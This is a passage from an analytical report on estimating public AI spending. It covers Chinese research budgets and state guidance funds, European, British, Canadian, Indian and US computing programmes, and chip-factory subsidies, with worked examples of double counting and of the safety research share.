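Without a new study, an analyst can apply CSET's old AI shares to newer budgets. The 2022 accounts are detailed enough for this, listing 133.2 billion yuan for basic research, 375.3 billion for applied research and experimental development, and 386.1 billion with no stated purpose. The research lines total 508.5 billion yuan, reasonably close to the 547.1 billion of government-funded R&D that Caixin Global reports for that year.

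The national budget for 2025 is less informative. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* notes that it contains no detailed breakdown of national spending. A calculation for 2025 therefore has to assume that the money was divided in the same way as in 2022. These are the results at CSET's exchange rate:

| | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's estimate for 2018 | $2.0bn | $8.4bn |
| 2022 accounts, with the old AI shares | $2.2bn | $9.4bn |
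| 2025 total divided as in 2022, with the old AI shares | $2.6bn | $11.3bn |
| The same for 2025, with every AI share doubled | $5.2bn | $22.5bn |

The estimate for 2022 is only about a tenth higher than the one for 2018. Spending on basic research doubled, but spending on applied research and experimental development, which account for most of the estimate, barely grew.

The old shares can also distort the estimate when priorities change. According to Yicai, the central budget for 2026 raises basic research by 16.3 percent and cuts applied research by about 13.3 percent. CSET's shares are lower for basic research than for applied research, so moving 10 billion yuan from applied to basic research reduces the upper estimate by 0.7 billion yuan, even if the government moves the money specifically to pay for more basic AI research.

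The most doubtful assumption is that AI still takes the same share of research as in 2018. Acharya and Arnold found that NSFC's spending on AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, and their sample predates ChatGPT by more than three years. NSFC's grant budget has also grown, from about 30 billion yuan in 2018 to 41.9 billion in 2026 (CGTN, 2026). Applying the 2018 shares to this larger budget would miss any further shift towards AI.

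The last row of the table shows the estimates if the shares have doubled. Its upper figure requires AI to make up a fifth of all applied research and experimental development. That may be too high, but nobody has published the project counts that would rule it out. CSET's firmest finding, that public AI research cost less than tens of billions of dollars, therefore holds for 2018 but may not hold today.

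## Chinese state investment funds

Research budgets leave out the money Chinese governments put into companies by buying shares. Much of it passes through guidance funds, which invest in industries the state favours. The best-known estimates of these funds' AI investment are $2–8 billion for 2018 and $184 billion for 2000–2023. Adding such sums to research budgets could more than double the total for China's public AI spending.

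### How a guidance fund works

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) draws on hundreds of Chinese-language documents to describe how the funds operate. A central, provincial or city agency sets up a fund, announces a target size and contributes part of the money from its budget. It then seeks the rest, usually 70 to 80 percent, from other investors. Officials call this outside money "social capital".

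Many of the investors in Chinese state investment funds are state-owned companies and state-run banks. Suppose a city puts 20 million yuan from its budget into a fund, a state bank puts in 50 million and a private investor puts in 30 million. Someone estimating public investment could defend counting the city's 20 million, the 70 million from the city and the bank together, or the fund's full 100 million.

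Beraja and colleagues instead write that the government supplies most of a fund's capital. At least one recent case fits the lower share better. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026), three city-owned funds plan to put 4.71 billion yuan into 17 smaller funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan, a 21 percent share. Six of the 17 funds focus on AI, and the others on chips or biomedicine.

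Guidance funds are usually limited partnerships. A general partner chooses the investments, while limited partners supply money and share the gains and losses. The general partner can be a state investment company or an outside professional manager. To attract other investors, the government may give up part of its own return or cover their losses.

Many guidance funds, like the three in Shanghai, invest in other funds instead of companies. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of the money from government funds went through such intermediate funds. Private investors use them too. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that the luggage maker Anhui Korrun invested in a fund that then paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.83 percent stake in the AI company DeepSeek. Finding out how much state money reaches AI companies requires following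 similar chains of investment.

### Targets, money raised and money invested

By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). They had raised only 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43 percent of the target. Luong and colleagues also found that the funds leave much of the money they raise uninvested, and that many have trouble finding suitable companies to invest in.

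Acharya and Arnold note that most funds plan to spend their capital over up to ten years. A fund with a target of 10 billion yuan might raise 4.3 billion and invest it over ten years, at 430 million a year. Comparing its target with an annual research budget would overstate its yearly investment more than twentyfold.

Most of this money also has little to do with AI. Local governments created most of the funds, mainly to support local industry and infrastructure.

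### CSET's estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold added an estimate of guidance fund investment to their CSET study of research spending. They picked 48 funds that appeared in late 2018 to focus on AI or on strategic or emerging technologies, and then narrowed down the total in steps:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announced targets | None | $628bn |
| Money raised | A third of the targets, as for guidance funds overall | $209bn |
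| Money invested in 2018 | A fifth of the money raised, the pace of the state's chip fund | About $40bn |
| Money invested in AI | About 5–20%, roughly twice AI's share of state research programmes | $2–8bn |

Acharya and Arnold considered these assumptions generous and suspected the true figure was lower. For example, the chip fund invested unusually fast. If the 48 funds had spread their money evenly over ten years, the result would be $1–4 billion.

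The method can also undercount investment, because it leaves out any AI companies backed by the more than one thousand other guidance funds that existed at the time.

### Tracing the money through four layers

Beraja and colleagues started from actual investments instead of targets. They combined two commercial databases of venture capital deals with Tianyancha, a database of China's company registrations, which lists shareholders. They then traced the holdings of 1,863 government funds from one fund to the next, up to four layers down, stopping when they reached a company that makes goods or provides services. This linked more than 90 percent of the money to 45,419 such companies.

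The paper doesn't explain how it divides money that passes through a shared fund. Suppose a guidance fund supplies 20 million yuan of a sub-fund's 100 million yuan, and the sub-fund then invests 50 million yuan in an AI company. The guidance fund's proportional share of that investment is 10 million yuan. Counting the whole investment would make the figure five times as large.

To identify AI companies, Beraja and colleagues searched the business descriptions in about 80 million registration records for 13 terms. The terms range from specific ones, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", to broad ones, such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies matched.

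A pool that large must include many companies that do little AI work. Companies don't always do everything their registered descriptions allow. By 2023, the average company in the pool had produced fewer than one software product. A maker of automated packing machines could qualify, and a state fund's entire investment in it would then count as AI investment.

Only 9,623 of the 1.4 million companies received government money, and they were far more active than the rest. Those in the paper's comparison of local and outside investors had produced an average of about 20 software products each. The breadth of the pool is therefore a smaller problem for the investment total than one might expect from its size, although the total can still include a lot of robotics and automation.

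Readers can easily confuse the number of AI-related firms with the number that received investment. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the paper, states that 23 percent of the investment went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, which would average about $130,000 each. The money actually went to 9,623 firms, which received an average of about $19 million each.

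### Where the $184 billion comes from

Stanford HAI reports that guidance funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Both numbers come from Beraja and colleagues' paper, which also gives AI's share of the investment as 23 percent, although $184 billion is about 20 percent of $912 billion.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that $912 billion is the funds' total capital, not the amount they invested. The introduction says the funds "invested in 912 billion USD" over the decade to mid-2023, but the data section calls the same number their "total capital". If $184 billion is 23 percent of the money invested, the funds had invested about $800 billion of their $912 billion.

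The funds' history supports reading the $912 billion as money raised rather than money invested. They had raised $672 billion by early 2020, so $912 billion is a plausible total for fundraising three years later. Luong and colleagues found so much of the money unused that it would be a surprisingly high total for investment.

Alternatively, the 23 percent may apply only to the money that the researchers could trace to companies. Ninety percent of $912 billion is $821 billion, and 23 percent of that is $189 billion, close to the published $184 billion. Under either explanation, $184 billion is a better figure for AI investment than $210 billion, because the paper reports it directly as the sum of more than 20,000 transactions.

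The $184 billion is a multi-year total, so comparing it with annual spending requires a yearly average. That average is about $8 billion over the whole period, or about $18 billion over the last ten years if nearly all of the money was invested then. The second figure is probably closer for recent years, since Beraja and colleagues found steady growth from 2015.

The $18 billion average is two to nine times CSET's estimate for 2018, probably in large part because Beraja and colleagues include every government fund they could find and define AI companies broadly. The estimates also have different weaknesses. CSET's depends on three assumed percentages, while Beraja and colleagues rely on keywords and don't explain how they treat shared funds.

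### Whether the money counts

Acharya and Arnold left guidance funds out of their research estimate because the funds buy shares in businesses, much as private investors do. They knew of no rule that reserved the money for R&D, and they expected companies to spend only a fraction of it on research. Some of the money also goes to established companies or to projects such as industrial parks.

Luong and colleagues describe a company in the city of Weifang that had developed an eight-speed automatic gearbox but couldn't afford to mass-produce it. The city set up a fund that gave the company 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million yuan in debt funding to build a production line. The research was already finished, so under the OECD's rules none of this money would count as R&D.

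Leaving the funds out of every total would also mislead, because in many cities they replaced subsidies. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) studies a 2014 reform that tightened local budgets and made it harder for cities to subsidise companies. Subsidies fell in the following years. Wuhan announced in 2015 that it would put industrial development money into equity investments instead of subsidies.

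Cheng and colleagues compared cities that had relied on subsidies to different degrees. For each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate, government venture investment rose by 0.4 percent after 2014. The effect is small, but it suggests that some of the growth in state funds replaced earlier subsidies. An estimate that counted subsidies but not equity would show support falling even if cities had only switched from one to the other.

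The state also directs the money and carries much of the risk. Beraja and colleagues report that a government agency typically keeps a veto over a fund's investments. Acharya and Arnold note that guidance funds often bear most of the losses when investments fail.

It is less clear that the state directs the money towards AI in particular. AI companies received 23 percent of government funds' investment and 21 percent of private funds' investment. Government funds would have invested a similar share in AI if they had copied the private market. They may still affect which AI companies get money, or where, since government investment is more common in poorer provinces.

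Guidance funds therefore belong in a broad measure of the capital the state directs to AI companies, but not in a measure of AI research. The same rule would apply to state investments in companies that work on AI safety.

### Three ways to value a stake

Analysts who include guidance funds can count their full value, only the state's contribution, or only the subsidy equivalent. The full value includes money from private investors, so it overstates what the public pays. The state's contribution is a better measure of public money, but it depends on who counts as the state.

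The state's share of a fund's capital is often 20 to 30 percent if only the sponsoring government's money is counted, and much higher if money from state companies and banks is included. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021.

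Cheng and colleagues used a different test, classifying a fund as government-affiliated if a state body ultimately held more than 25 percent of it. Funds that met this test made 107,109 of the 415,662 venture investments in their data, or 26 percent. That figure counts deals over many years, while Chen's measures money in a single year. The test also treats a fund that is 30 percent state-owned as fully public and one that is 20 percent state-owned as not public at all.

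The subsidy equivalent is usually the smallest of the three. Suppose a city puts 20 million yuan into a fund of 100 million, and the fund is equally likely to end up worth 140 million or 60 million. If the city invests on the same terms as the other investors, it gets back either 28 million or 12 million. The average is the 20 million it put in, so the subsidy equivalent is zero, ignoring interest and any reward for risk.

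If the city agrees to take the first losses, it still gets 28 million yuan in the good case but nothing in the bad one, so it gets 14 million on average and the subsidy equivalent is 6 million. If the city also gives up its profit in the good case, the average falls to 10 million and the subsidy equivalent rises to 10 million, a tenth of the fund.

The next table applies these rules to AI investment of $8 billion a year, which is the top of CSET's range and close to the long-run annual average of the $184 billion. It also includes $5 billion of public AI research, which is within CSET's range for 2018, and an assumed $20 million of safety research. The 25 percent is the middle of the usual range for sponsors, and the 10 percent comes from the example above.

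| What counts | Part of the funds' money | Amount | Total with research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 100% | $8.0bn | $13.0bn | 0.15% |
| All state-affiliated investors | 90% | $7.2bn | $12.2bn | 0.16% |
| Sponsoring governments only | 25% | $2.0bn | $7.0bn | 0.29% |
| Subsidy equivalent | 10% | $0.8bn | $5.8bn | 0.34% |
| Research only | 0% | $0 | $5.0bn | 0.40% |

The safety share more than doubles from the first row to the last. Using the $628 billion in targets from CSET's 48 funds would change it far more, cutting it to 0.003 percent.

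The subsidy equivalent is the least certain row, because nobody seems to have measured the subsidy in these funds. Beraja and colleagues found mixed evidence. Before the investment, privately backed companies had produced about three times as much software as government-backed ones, so private investors might have demanded better terms from the weaker companies. But the government-backed companies' software output then grew faster, and 52 percent of the government funds' AI portfolio was in companies that private funds also backed. The faster growth and the shared investments suggest that the state did not overpay for many of its stakes.

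### Funds announced in 2025 and 2026

The largest new fund is the national venture capital guidance fund. Stanford HAI's timeline of 2025 lists it as a $138 billion fund, but that figure is the 1 trillion yuan the fund is intended to mobilise from all investors. The central government's contribution is a tenth of that, 100 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) reports that two months after the launch, an official still described the fund by its "estimated total scale" of 1 trillion yuan.

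The fund has three tiers. The national company invests in three regional funds, which are to invest in more than 600 sub-funds and directly in some projects. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that the sub-funds may average at most 1 billion yuan each. At that size, 600 of them would hold 600 billion yuan, so reaching 1 trillion would take more sub-funds or other sources of money.

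News reports differ on the size of the regional funds. Ouyang gives more than 50 billion yuan for all three together, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gives more than 50 billion yuan each. TMTPost's *China Launches Three 50 Billion-Yuan Funds to Back “Hard Technology”* (2025), citing the state broadcaster, supports the larger figure, which is also more plausible because the regional funds are supposed to add other investors' money to the central government's 100 billion yuan.

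The fund invests in AI, chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, aerospace and other fields. AI companies received 23 percent of earlier government funds' investment, and the same share of this fund's central money would be 23 billion yuan. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reports that the fund will run for 20 years, so the average would be about 1.2 billion yuan, or $160 million, a year. Investment would probably be higher in the early years but still far below $138 billion.

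A separate fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, invests only in AI. The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm* reports that it has a registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan. Zhang (2025) reports that 60 billion yuan of this came from the third phase of the Big Fund, the state's fund for the chip industry.

That chip fund has 344 billion yuan from 19 state investors, including the finance ministry and six large state-owned banks. Adding the two funds together gives 404 billion yuan but counts the same 60 billion twice.

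State-owned companies are also setting up funds. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025) describes a fund for strategic industries with an initial size of 51 billion yuan. The state company that manages it plans to contribute about 15 billion yuan. The table compares the size of each new fund with its main state sponsor's contribution.

| Fund | Target or full size | From the main state sponsor | Sponsor's share |
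|---|---|---|---|
| National venture capital guidance fund | 1,000bn yuan | 100bn yuan, injected | 10% |
| National AI fund | 60.06bn yuan | 60bn yuan, injected | Almost 100% |
| Central state companies' fund | 51bn yuan | About 15bn yuan, planned | 29% |
| Shanghai's 17 sub-funds | 22.89bn yuan | 4.71bn yuan, planned | 21% |

Money counts as "injected" once it reaches the fund. It becomes an investment in AI only when that fund, or another fund further down the chain, buys a stake in an AI company. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) noted reports in June 2026 that the national AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* later found that powerful state-backed institutions were among the investors in a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion.

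State investment in DeepSeek has come from state-owned companies as well as guidance funds. Registration records list the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom among its investors, along with private companies such as Tencent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. An estimate that counts only guidance funds would miss the two telecom companies' money, but counting the whole round as state investment would include Tencent's.

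### State equity outside China

Other governments also buy shares in technology companies. Cheng and colleagues trace the practice to a US programme for small businesses that began in 1958, and they mention In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, and public funds in Germany and Finland. They also list DARPA, but it mainly pays for research. Its AI budget is already in the NITRD tables, so adding it to an equity total would count it twice.

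The US government has recently made larger purchases. Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment*, a market analysis, reports that the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025 and committed $2 billion to stakes in nine quantum-computing companies in 2026. Neither is purely an AI investment, but The Wire China mentions reports that the administration had discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other AI companies.

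A purchase like that could greatly increase the US total if it were counted at full value. Buying $10 billion of shares in an AI company, for example, would add more than all the federal AI grants and contracts that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, about $5.9 billion. If safety spending were $50 million, its share would fall from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, even though no research budget had changed. If the government paid the market price, the subsidy equivalent would be zero, so counting only that would leave the share at 0.8 percent.

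Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, usually seek a financial return, so their subsidy equivalent may be close to zero even when their stakes are large. They also invest abroad. Stanford HAI lists MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, as a partner in Stargate, a project to build AI data centres in the United States. Analysts would count MGX's money in the United Arab Emirates' total if they sort investment by who pays, or in the American total if they sort it by location.

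Public investment banks, such as France's Bpifrance, both make loans and buy shares, so an analyst has to work out the subsidy in each kind of deal separately.

Comparisons between countries need to classify all of these investors by the same rule. China's $184 billion consists of share purchases, whereas the $20.4 billion of US federal AI awards that Stanford HAI found for 2013–24 consists of grants and contracts. Private investment would be a closer match for guidance funds, as Acharya and Arnold argued. In Stanford HAI's data, AI companies in the United States attracted $757 billion of private investment from 2013 to 2025, compared with $132 billion for those in China. Adding the $184 billion to China's figure would cut the US lead from almost six to one to about 2.4 to one.

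This adjustment is rough because the periods differ and the two Chinese figures may overlap. Of the 9,623 AI companies that received government money, 4,115 also had private venture investors. If a database of private deals records the full value of a funding round that a state fund joined, adding the state fund's investment counts that investment twice.

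## Public spending on computing capacity and chip factories

Supercomputers and chip factories can cost more than all the AI research a government funds. Stanford HAI counted about $5.9 billion in US federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements for 2024, while the main US law on chipmaking provides $52.7 billion over about five years. Figures for these programmes come from laws, budgets and announcements, which often give a single total for many years and include money that governments only hope private investors will add.

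### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports that EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI factories, which offer computing and free support to small companies. One of the 12, Alice Recoque, is not due to arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), which also places Germany's JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems.

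*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows the EU to put up to €4.12 billion into EuroHPC, provided that participating countries at least match it. Together, that is about €8.2 billion over the EU's 2021–27 budget period, or €1.2 billion a year. This total is a poor measure of AI spending because it is a ceiling and also covers quantum computers, research and machines that scientists use for many other purposes.

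Gigafactories are a newer and much larger project. A paper from the Council of the European Union describes sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000.

News reports have given very different sums for the EU's AI gigafactories. The Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described the EU as offering €10 billion. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) explains that the €10 billion combines European and national money, and that Brussels hopes it will attract at least €20 billion of private investment. Half of the €10 billion would come from the EU itself. Open Future's *The shaky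 sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) found that €1 billion of that half was committed under the current budget and the other €4 billion was planned for after 2027, under a budget the EU has yet to adopt.

| What the figure includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public and private investment | More than €30bn |
| EU and national money, including the next EU budget | Up to €10bn |
| EU money, including the next budget | Up to €5bn |
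| EU money under the current budget, with the minimum national match | €2bn |
| EU money under the current budget | €1bn |
| Payments to gigafactory operators by early December 2026 | None |

EuroHPC has not chosen any operators, so nobody has received any money. It first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had come in and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. By the end of November, the deadline had moved again, to 30 December, for one of the two groups of sites, the one Spain is bidding in. EuroHPC plans to select the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to start operating within 18 months.

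The regulation limits the EU's contribution to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Participating countries must at least match that contribution, and the companies pay the remaining capital cost and all running costs. Suppose a gigafactory costs €4 billion, of which €3 billion is for computing equipment. The EU could pay up to €510 million. If the host country paid the same, public money would total €1.02 billion, about a quarter of the capital cost.

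The limit also explains the headline. If €5 billion of EU money is 17 percent of the equipment, the equipment costs about €29 billion.

The form of the support affects when it should count. The regulation lets the EU either help pay for the equipment, and so own part of it, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC chose to buy time, so the operators must finance the sites themselves, and the public pays once the machines are running. If the €2 billion available under the current budget buys five years of computing time, spending will average €400 million a year, probably starting in 2028. The obligations would appear earlier, when EuroHPC signs the contracts.

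National announcements can include money that is also in the EU total. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal's bid comes with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. Adding the EU's own budget to a €400 million figure for Portugal would count EuroHPC's €200 million twice.

Money can also be recorded as spent before it buys anything. The regulation let countries transfer unused grants from the EU's pandemic recovery fund to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026, and the EU then treated those countries as having met the fund's deadline. A table of recovery spending could therefore show the money as used for AI while it is still in EuroHPC's accounts.

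### Programmes in Britain, Canada, India and the United States

The UK's public AI computing programme is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for universities, companies and public bodies. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the cost of the programme's first stage at £250 million, which paid for machines in Cambridge and Bristol. Both are running, and the government has just published the first evaluation of them.

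The UK government's *UK compute roadmap* commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, or about £400 million a year. Only part of this is specifically for AI. According to UKRI, the country's main public research funder, £1 billion is for expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold, and up to £750 million is for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh that serves science in general. Announced spending can also be uncertain. According to Salmon, the current government and its predecessor argued at length about whether anyone had ever allocated money for the Edinburgh machine.

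Canada announced a five-year, C$2 billion computing strategy in 2024. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million was to help companies build or use commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million was to help smaller companies rent computing time. The C$700 million is public money, but the data centres it supports are mostly private. In one deal, the government promised the AI company Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre that another company would build.

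Canada's 2025 budget then announced C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, again over five years. Of this, C$800 million came from money the government had already set aside, so only C$125.6 million was new. Adding the whole sum to the C$2 billion would probably count most of it twice.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion, about $1.25 billion, for five years. Computing was the largest item, at ₹45.6 billion. Private companies buy and own most of the chips, and the mission pays up to 40 percent of approved users' bills. The programme's chips are therefore worth much more than the government spends on them.

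Budgets have been smaller than the plan implies. Split evenly, the plan would give the mission about ₹21 billion a year. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for 2025–26 but later cut its estimate to ₹8 billion, and it budgeted ₹10 billion for 2026–27.

The Indian plan is unusual in having a separate budget line for safety, called Safe and Trusted AI, which gets about ₹205 million. That is 0.20 percent of the whole mission's budget, or 0.35 percent if the computing money is left out.

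The US Energy Department has long bought supercomputers outright. El Capitan, which it uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, cost about $600 million. In October 2025 the department announced several AI machines that it would build with industry. Two of them, Lux and Discovery, belong to a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD that combines public and private money. The announcement did not give a separate figure for each machine. Another, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Stanford HAI also lists the Genesis Mission, a presidential order of November 2025 that puts the department in charge of a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order set goals for the department but could not provide new money, because only Congress can do that.

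The table shows the multi-year sums as annual averages. It leaves out the Energy Department because the department's announcements do not separate public from private money.

| Programme | Public money | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, EU and national money | Up to €8.2bn | 7 years | €1.2bn |
| EU gigafactories, current budget and national match | €2bn | 5 years of purchases | €0.4bn |
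| UK compute roadmap | Up to £2bn | About 5 years | £0.4bn |
| Canada's computing strategy | C$2bn | 5 years | C$0.4bn |
| IndiaAI Mission, computing only | ₹45.6bn | 5 years | ₹9.1bn, or about $0.1bn |

The two European rows may overlap, since the gigafactory money can come out of EuroHPC's general contribution.

### Whether computing belongs in the total

The case for including public computing is that modern AI depends on it. A research group that trains a large model may spend more on machine time than on salaries, so a total that leaves out the machines misses much of the research's cost. Equipment that a government buys for research also counts as R&D spending under the OECD's statistical rules. The case is especially strong for the gigafactories, because the regulation defines them as facilities for developing and running very large AI models.

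The case against counting this spending as AI spending is that most public supercomputers do many other things. Climate scientists, physicists and engineers used them long before AI became a common use. The British government promotes its AI Research Resource partly as a tool for medicine and climate research, and its press release about the Bristol machine mentions new treatments for disease, cleaner industries and ways to fight climate change. Some of that work will use AI methods, but a researcher could also run a conventional weather simulation on the same chips.

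Counting machines instead of money can also mislead, because a small university cluster adds as much to the count as a large system like JUPITER. Stanford HAI, for example, reports 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America by 2025.

A better method is to divide each machine's cost according to its use. Operators already record which project uses which processor and for how long. If AI projects take 60 percent of a machine's time, 60 percent of its annual cost can count as AI spending. The annual cost should include electricity, staff and the purchase price, which can be counted in full in the year of purchase or spread equally over the machine's life. R&D statistics count it in full in the year of purchase, but spreading it makes safety's share of AI spending vary less from year to year.

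The same rule has to apply to safety research, which also uses machine time. In 2023, the British government promised its AI safety institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, and free supercomputer time does not appear as a grant. Suppose a country gives €200 million in AI research grants, including €4 million for safety. It also runs a supercomputer that costs €100 million a year. AI projects use 60 percent of the machine's time, including 3 percent for safety.

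| What counts | Safety spending | AI spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants only | €4m | €200m | 2.0% |
| Grants and the whole machine, but no machine time for safety | €4m | €300m | 1.3% |
| Grants and AI's part of the machine, but no machine time for safety | €4m | €260m | 1.5% |
| Grants and machine time, for both AI and safety | €7m | €260m | 2.7% |

In this example, leaving machine time out of the safety figure cuts the share almost in half. The effect would be reversed if safety researchers used little computing.

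A spending total may already include public computing. The Energy Department reports AI research budgets to NITRD, and some of that money may pay for machines. Estimates from national accounts include all hardware that public bodies buy. An analyst who starts from either source should check what it covers before adding the cost of a computing programme, to avoid counting it twice.

### Chip factories

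Governments subsidise chip factories with grants, tax credits, loans and equity, and a headline figure can include any of them. The four programmes below are among the largest.

| Programme | Headline sum | Main forms of support |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | $52.7bn | Grants for factories, research money, and loans; tax credits are extra |
| EU Chips Act (2023) | €43bn, public and private | Mostly national grants to factories |
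| Japan's AI and chip plan (2024) | At least ¥10tn by fiscal 2030 | About ¥6tn in subsidies and research money; at least ¥4tn in equity and loan guarantees |
| Third phase of China's Big Fund (2024) | 344bn yuan | Equity |

The American $52.7 billion consists of $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research, $2 billion for defence, and $0.7 billion for international cooperation and training. Congress appropriated about $24 billion of it for fiscal year 2022, so an estimate based on appropriations would show a large peak that year and much less later.

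The law also allows up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, whose face value is not part of the $52.7 billion. The government can use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to cover the loans' expected cost to taxpayers. That $6 billion is 8 percent of the maximum lending.

The $52.7 billion also excludes the tax credit, which originally refunded 25 percent of what a company invested in a chip factory. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for factories that start operating in 2026 or later. The credit has no overall limit, so its cost depends on how much companies build. The CBO first expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years.

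A large factory's tax credit can be worth more than its grant. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for three plants in Arizona, which it then expected to cost more than $65 billion. If $50 billion of that qualified for the original 25% credit, TSMC would receive $12.5 billion, almost twice its grant, and an analyst who counted only grants would miss most of the support.

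Grants also take years to reach companies, because the US government pays as factories meet agreed milestones. Intel won an award of almost $7.9 billion in 2024 but had received only $2.2 billion when the government changed the deal in August 2025. The government then put the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a separate defence award, into Intel shares, for a total stake of $8.9 billion. Adding this stake to the original awards would count the same money twice. The cost to taxpayers also fell, even though the cash amount did not, because the government received shares in return for money it would otherwise have granted.

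The German government planned to give Intel almost €10 billion for a chip factory in Magdeburg. Intel cancelled the project in 2025, before construction began. Lists of European chip subsidies from 2023 or 2024 can still include the full amount.

The EU's €43 billion was the amount the European Commission, the EU's executive, expected public bodies and companies to invest by 2030, not a budget. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, put the expected total at €86 billion and found that the Commission was responsible for only €4.5 billion, or 5 percent. National governments and companies were to supply the rest. To find the public part, an analyst has to collect figures on each country's subsidies, which the Commission must approve under its competition rules.

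Japan's plan averages at least ¥1.4 trillion (roughly $9 billion) a year over the seven fiscal years to 2030. The industry ministry budgeted a similar amount for fiscal 2026, about ¥1.2 trillion for chips and AI. But the plan's total also covers both fields, and at least two-fifths of it may be equity or guarantees.

Estimates of annual spending by China's Big Fund depend on how many years the money is spread over. Its third phase may run for 15 years, which would average about 23 billion yuan ($3 billion) a year. If it invested a fifth of its money each year, the fast pace that CSET's researchers observed for the chip fund in 2018, it would spend 69 billion yuan (more than $9 billion) a year. Because the fund buys shares, the subsidy equivalent could be far lower than either figure. China also exempts some advanced chipmakers from corporate income tax for up to ten years, and that relief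 does not appear in the fund's accounts.

### How much of the output is for AI

Subsidised factories make some of the advanced chips that AI depends on. TSMC, for example, has made Nvidia's AI processors in Arizona since 2025. A government that wants a secure supply of such processors has to support the factories, so the subsidies are arguably part of its AI policy.

Most chips go into products other than AI systems, and AI was not the main reason for the American and European chip laws. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Chip shortages had recently stopped production at car factories in several countries, and both the US and the EU wanted to depend less on factories in East Asia. The US law reserves $2 billion for older types of chip, which cars and weapons use.

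No government appears to publish the AI share of the chips it subsidises. The best available evidence comes from what individual factories make and what their owners sell:

| Recipient | Public support | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Up to $458m in grants | Memory for AI processors |
| TSMC, Arizona | Up to $6.6bn in grants | Processors for phones, computers and AI |
| Texas Instruments, Texas and Utah | Up to $1.6bn in grants | Simple chips for cars, factories and electronics |
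| TSMC and partners, Dresden | €5bn from Germany | Chips for cars and industry |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto | Up to ¥476bn from Japan for the first plant | Camera sensors and chips for cars |

The share of TSMC's sales that counts as AI depends heavily on the definition. The company told investors that processors for AI in data centres brought in about 15 percent of its revenue in 2024. Its broader category of high-performance computing, which includes ordinary servers and personal computers, brought in 51 percent. The AI processor share has probably risen since, because demand for AI chips has grown faster than demand for phones.

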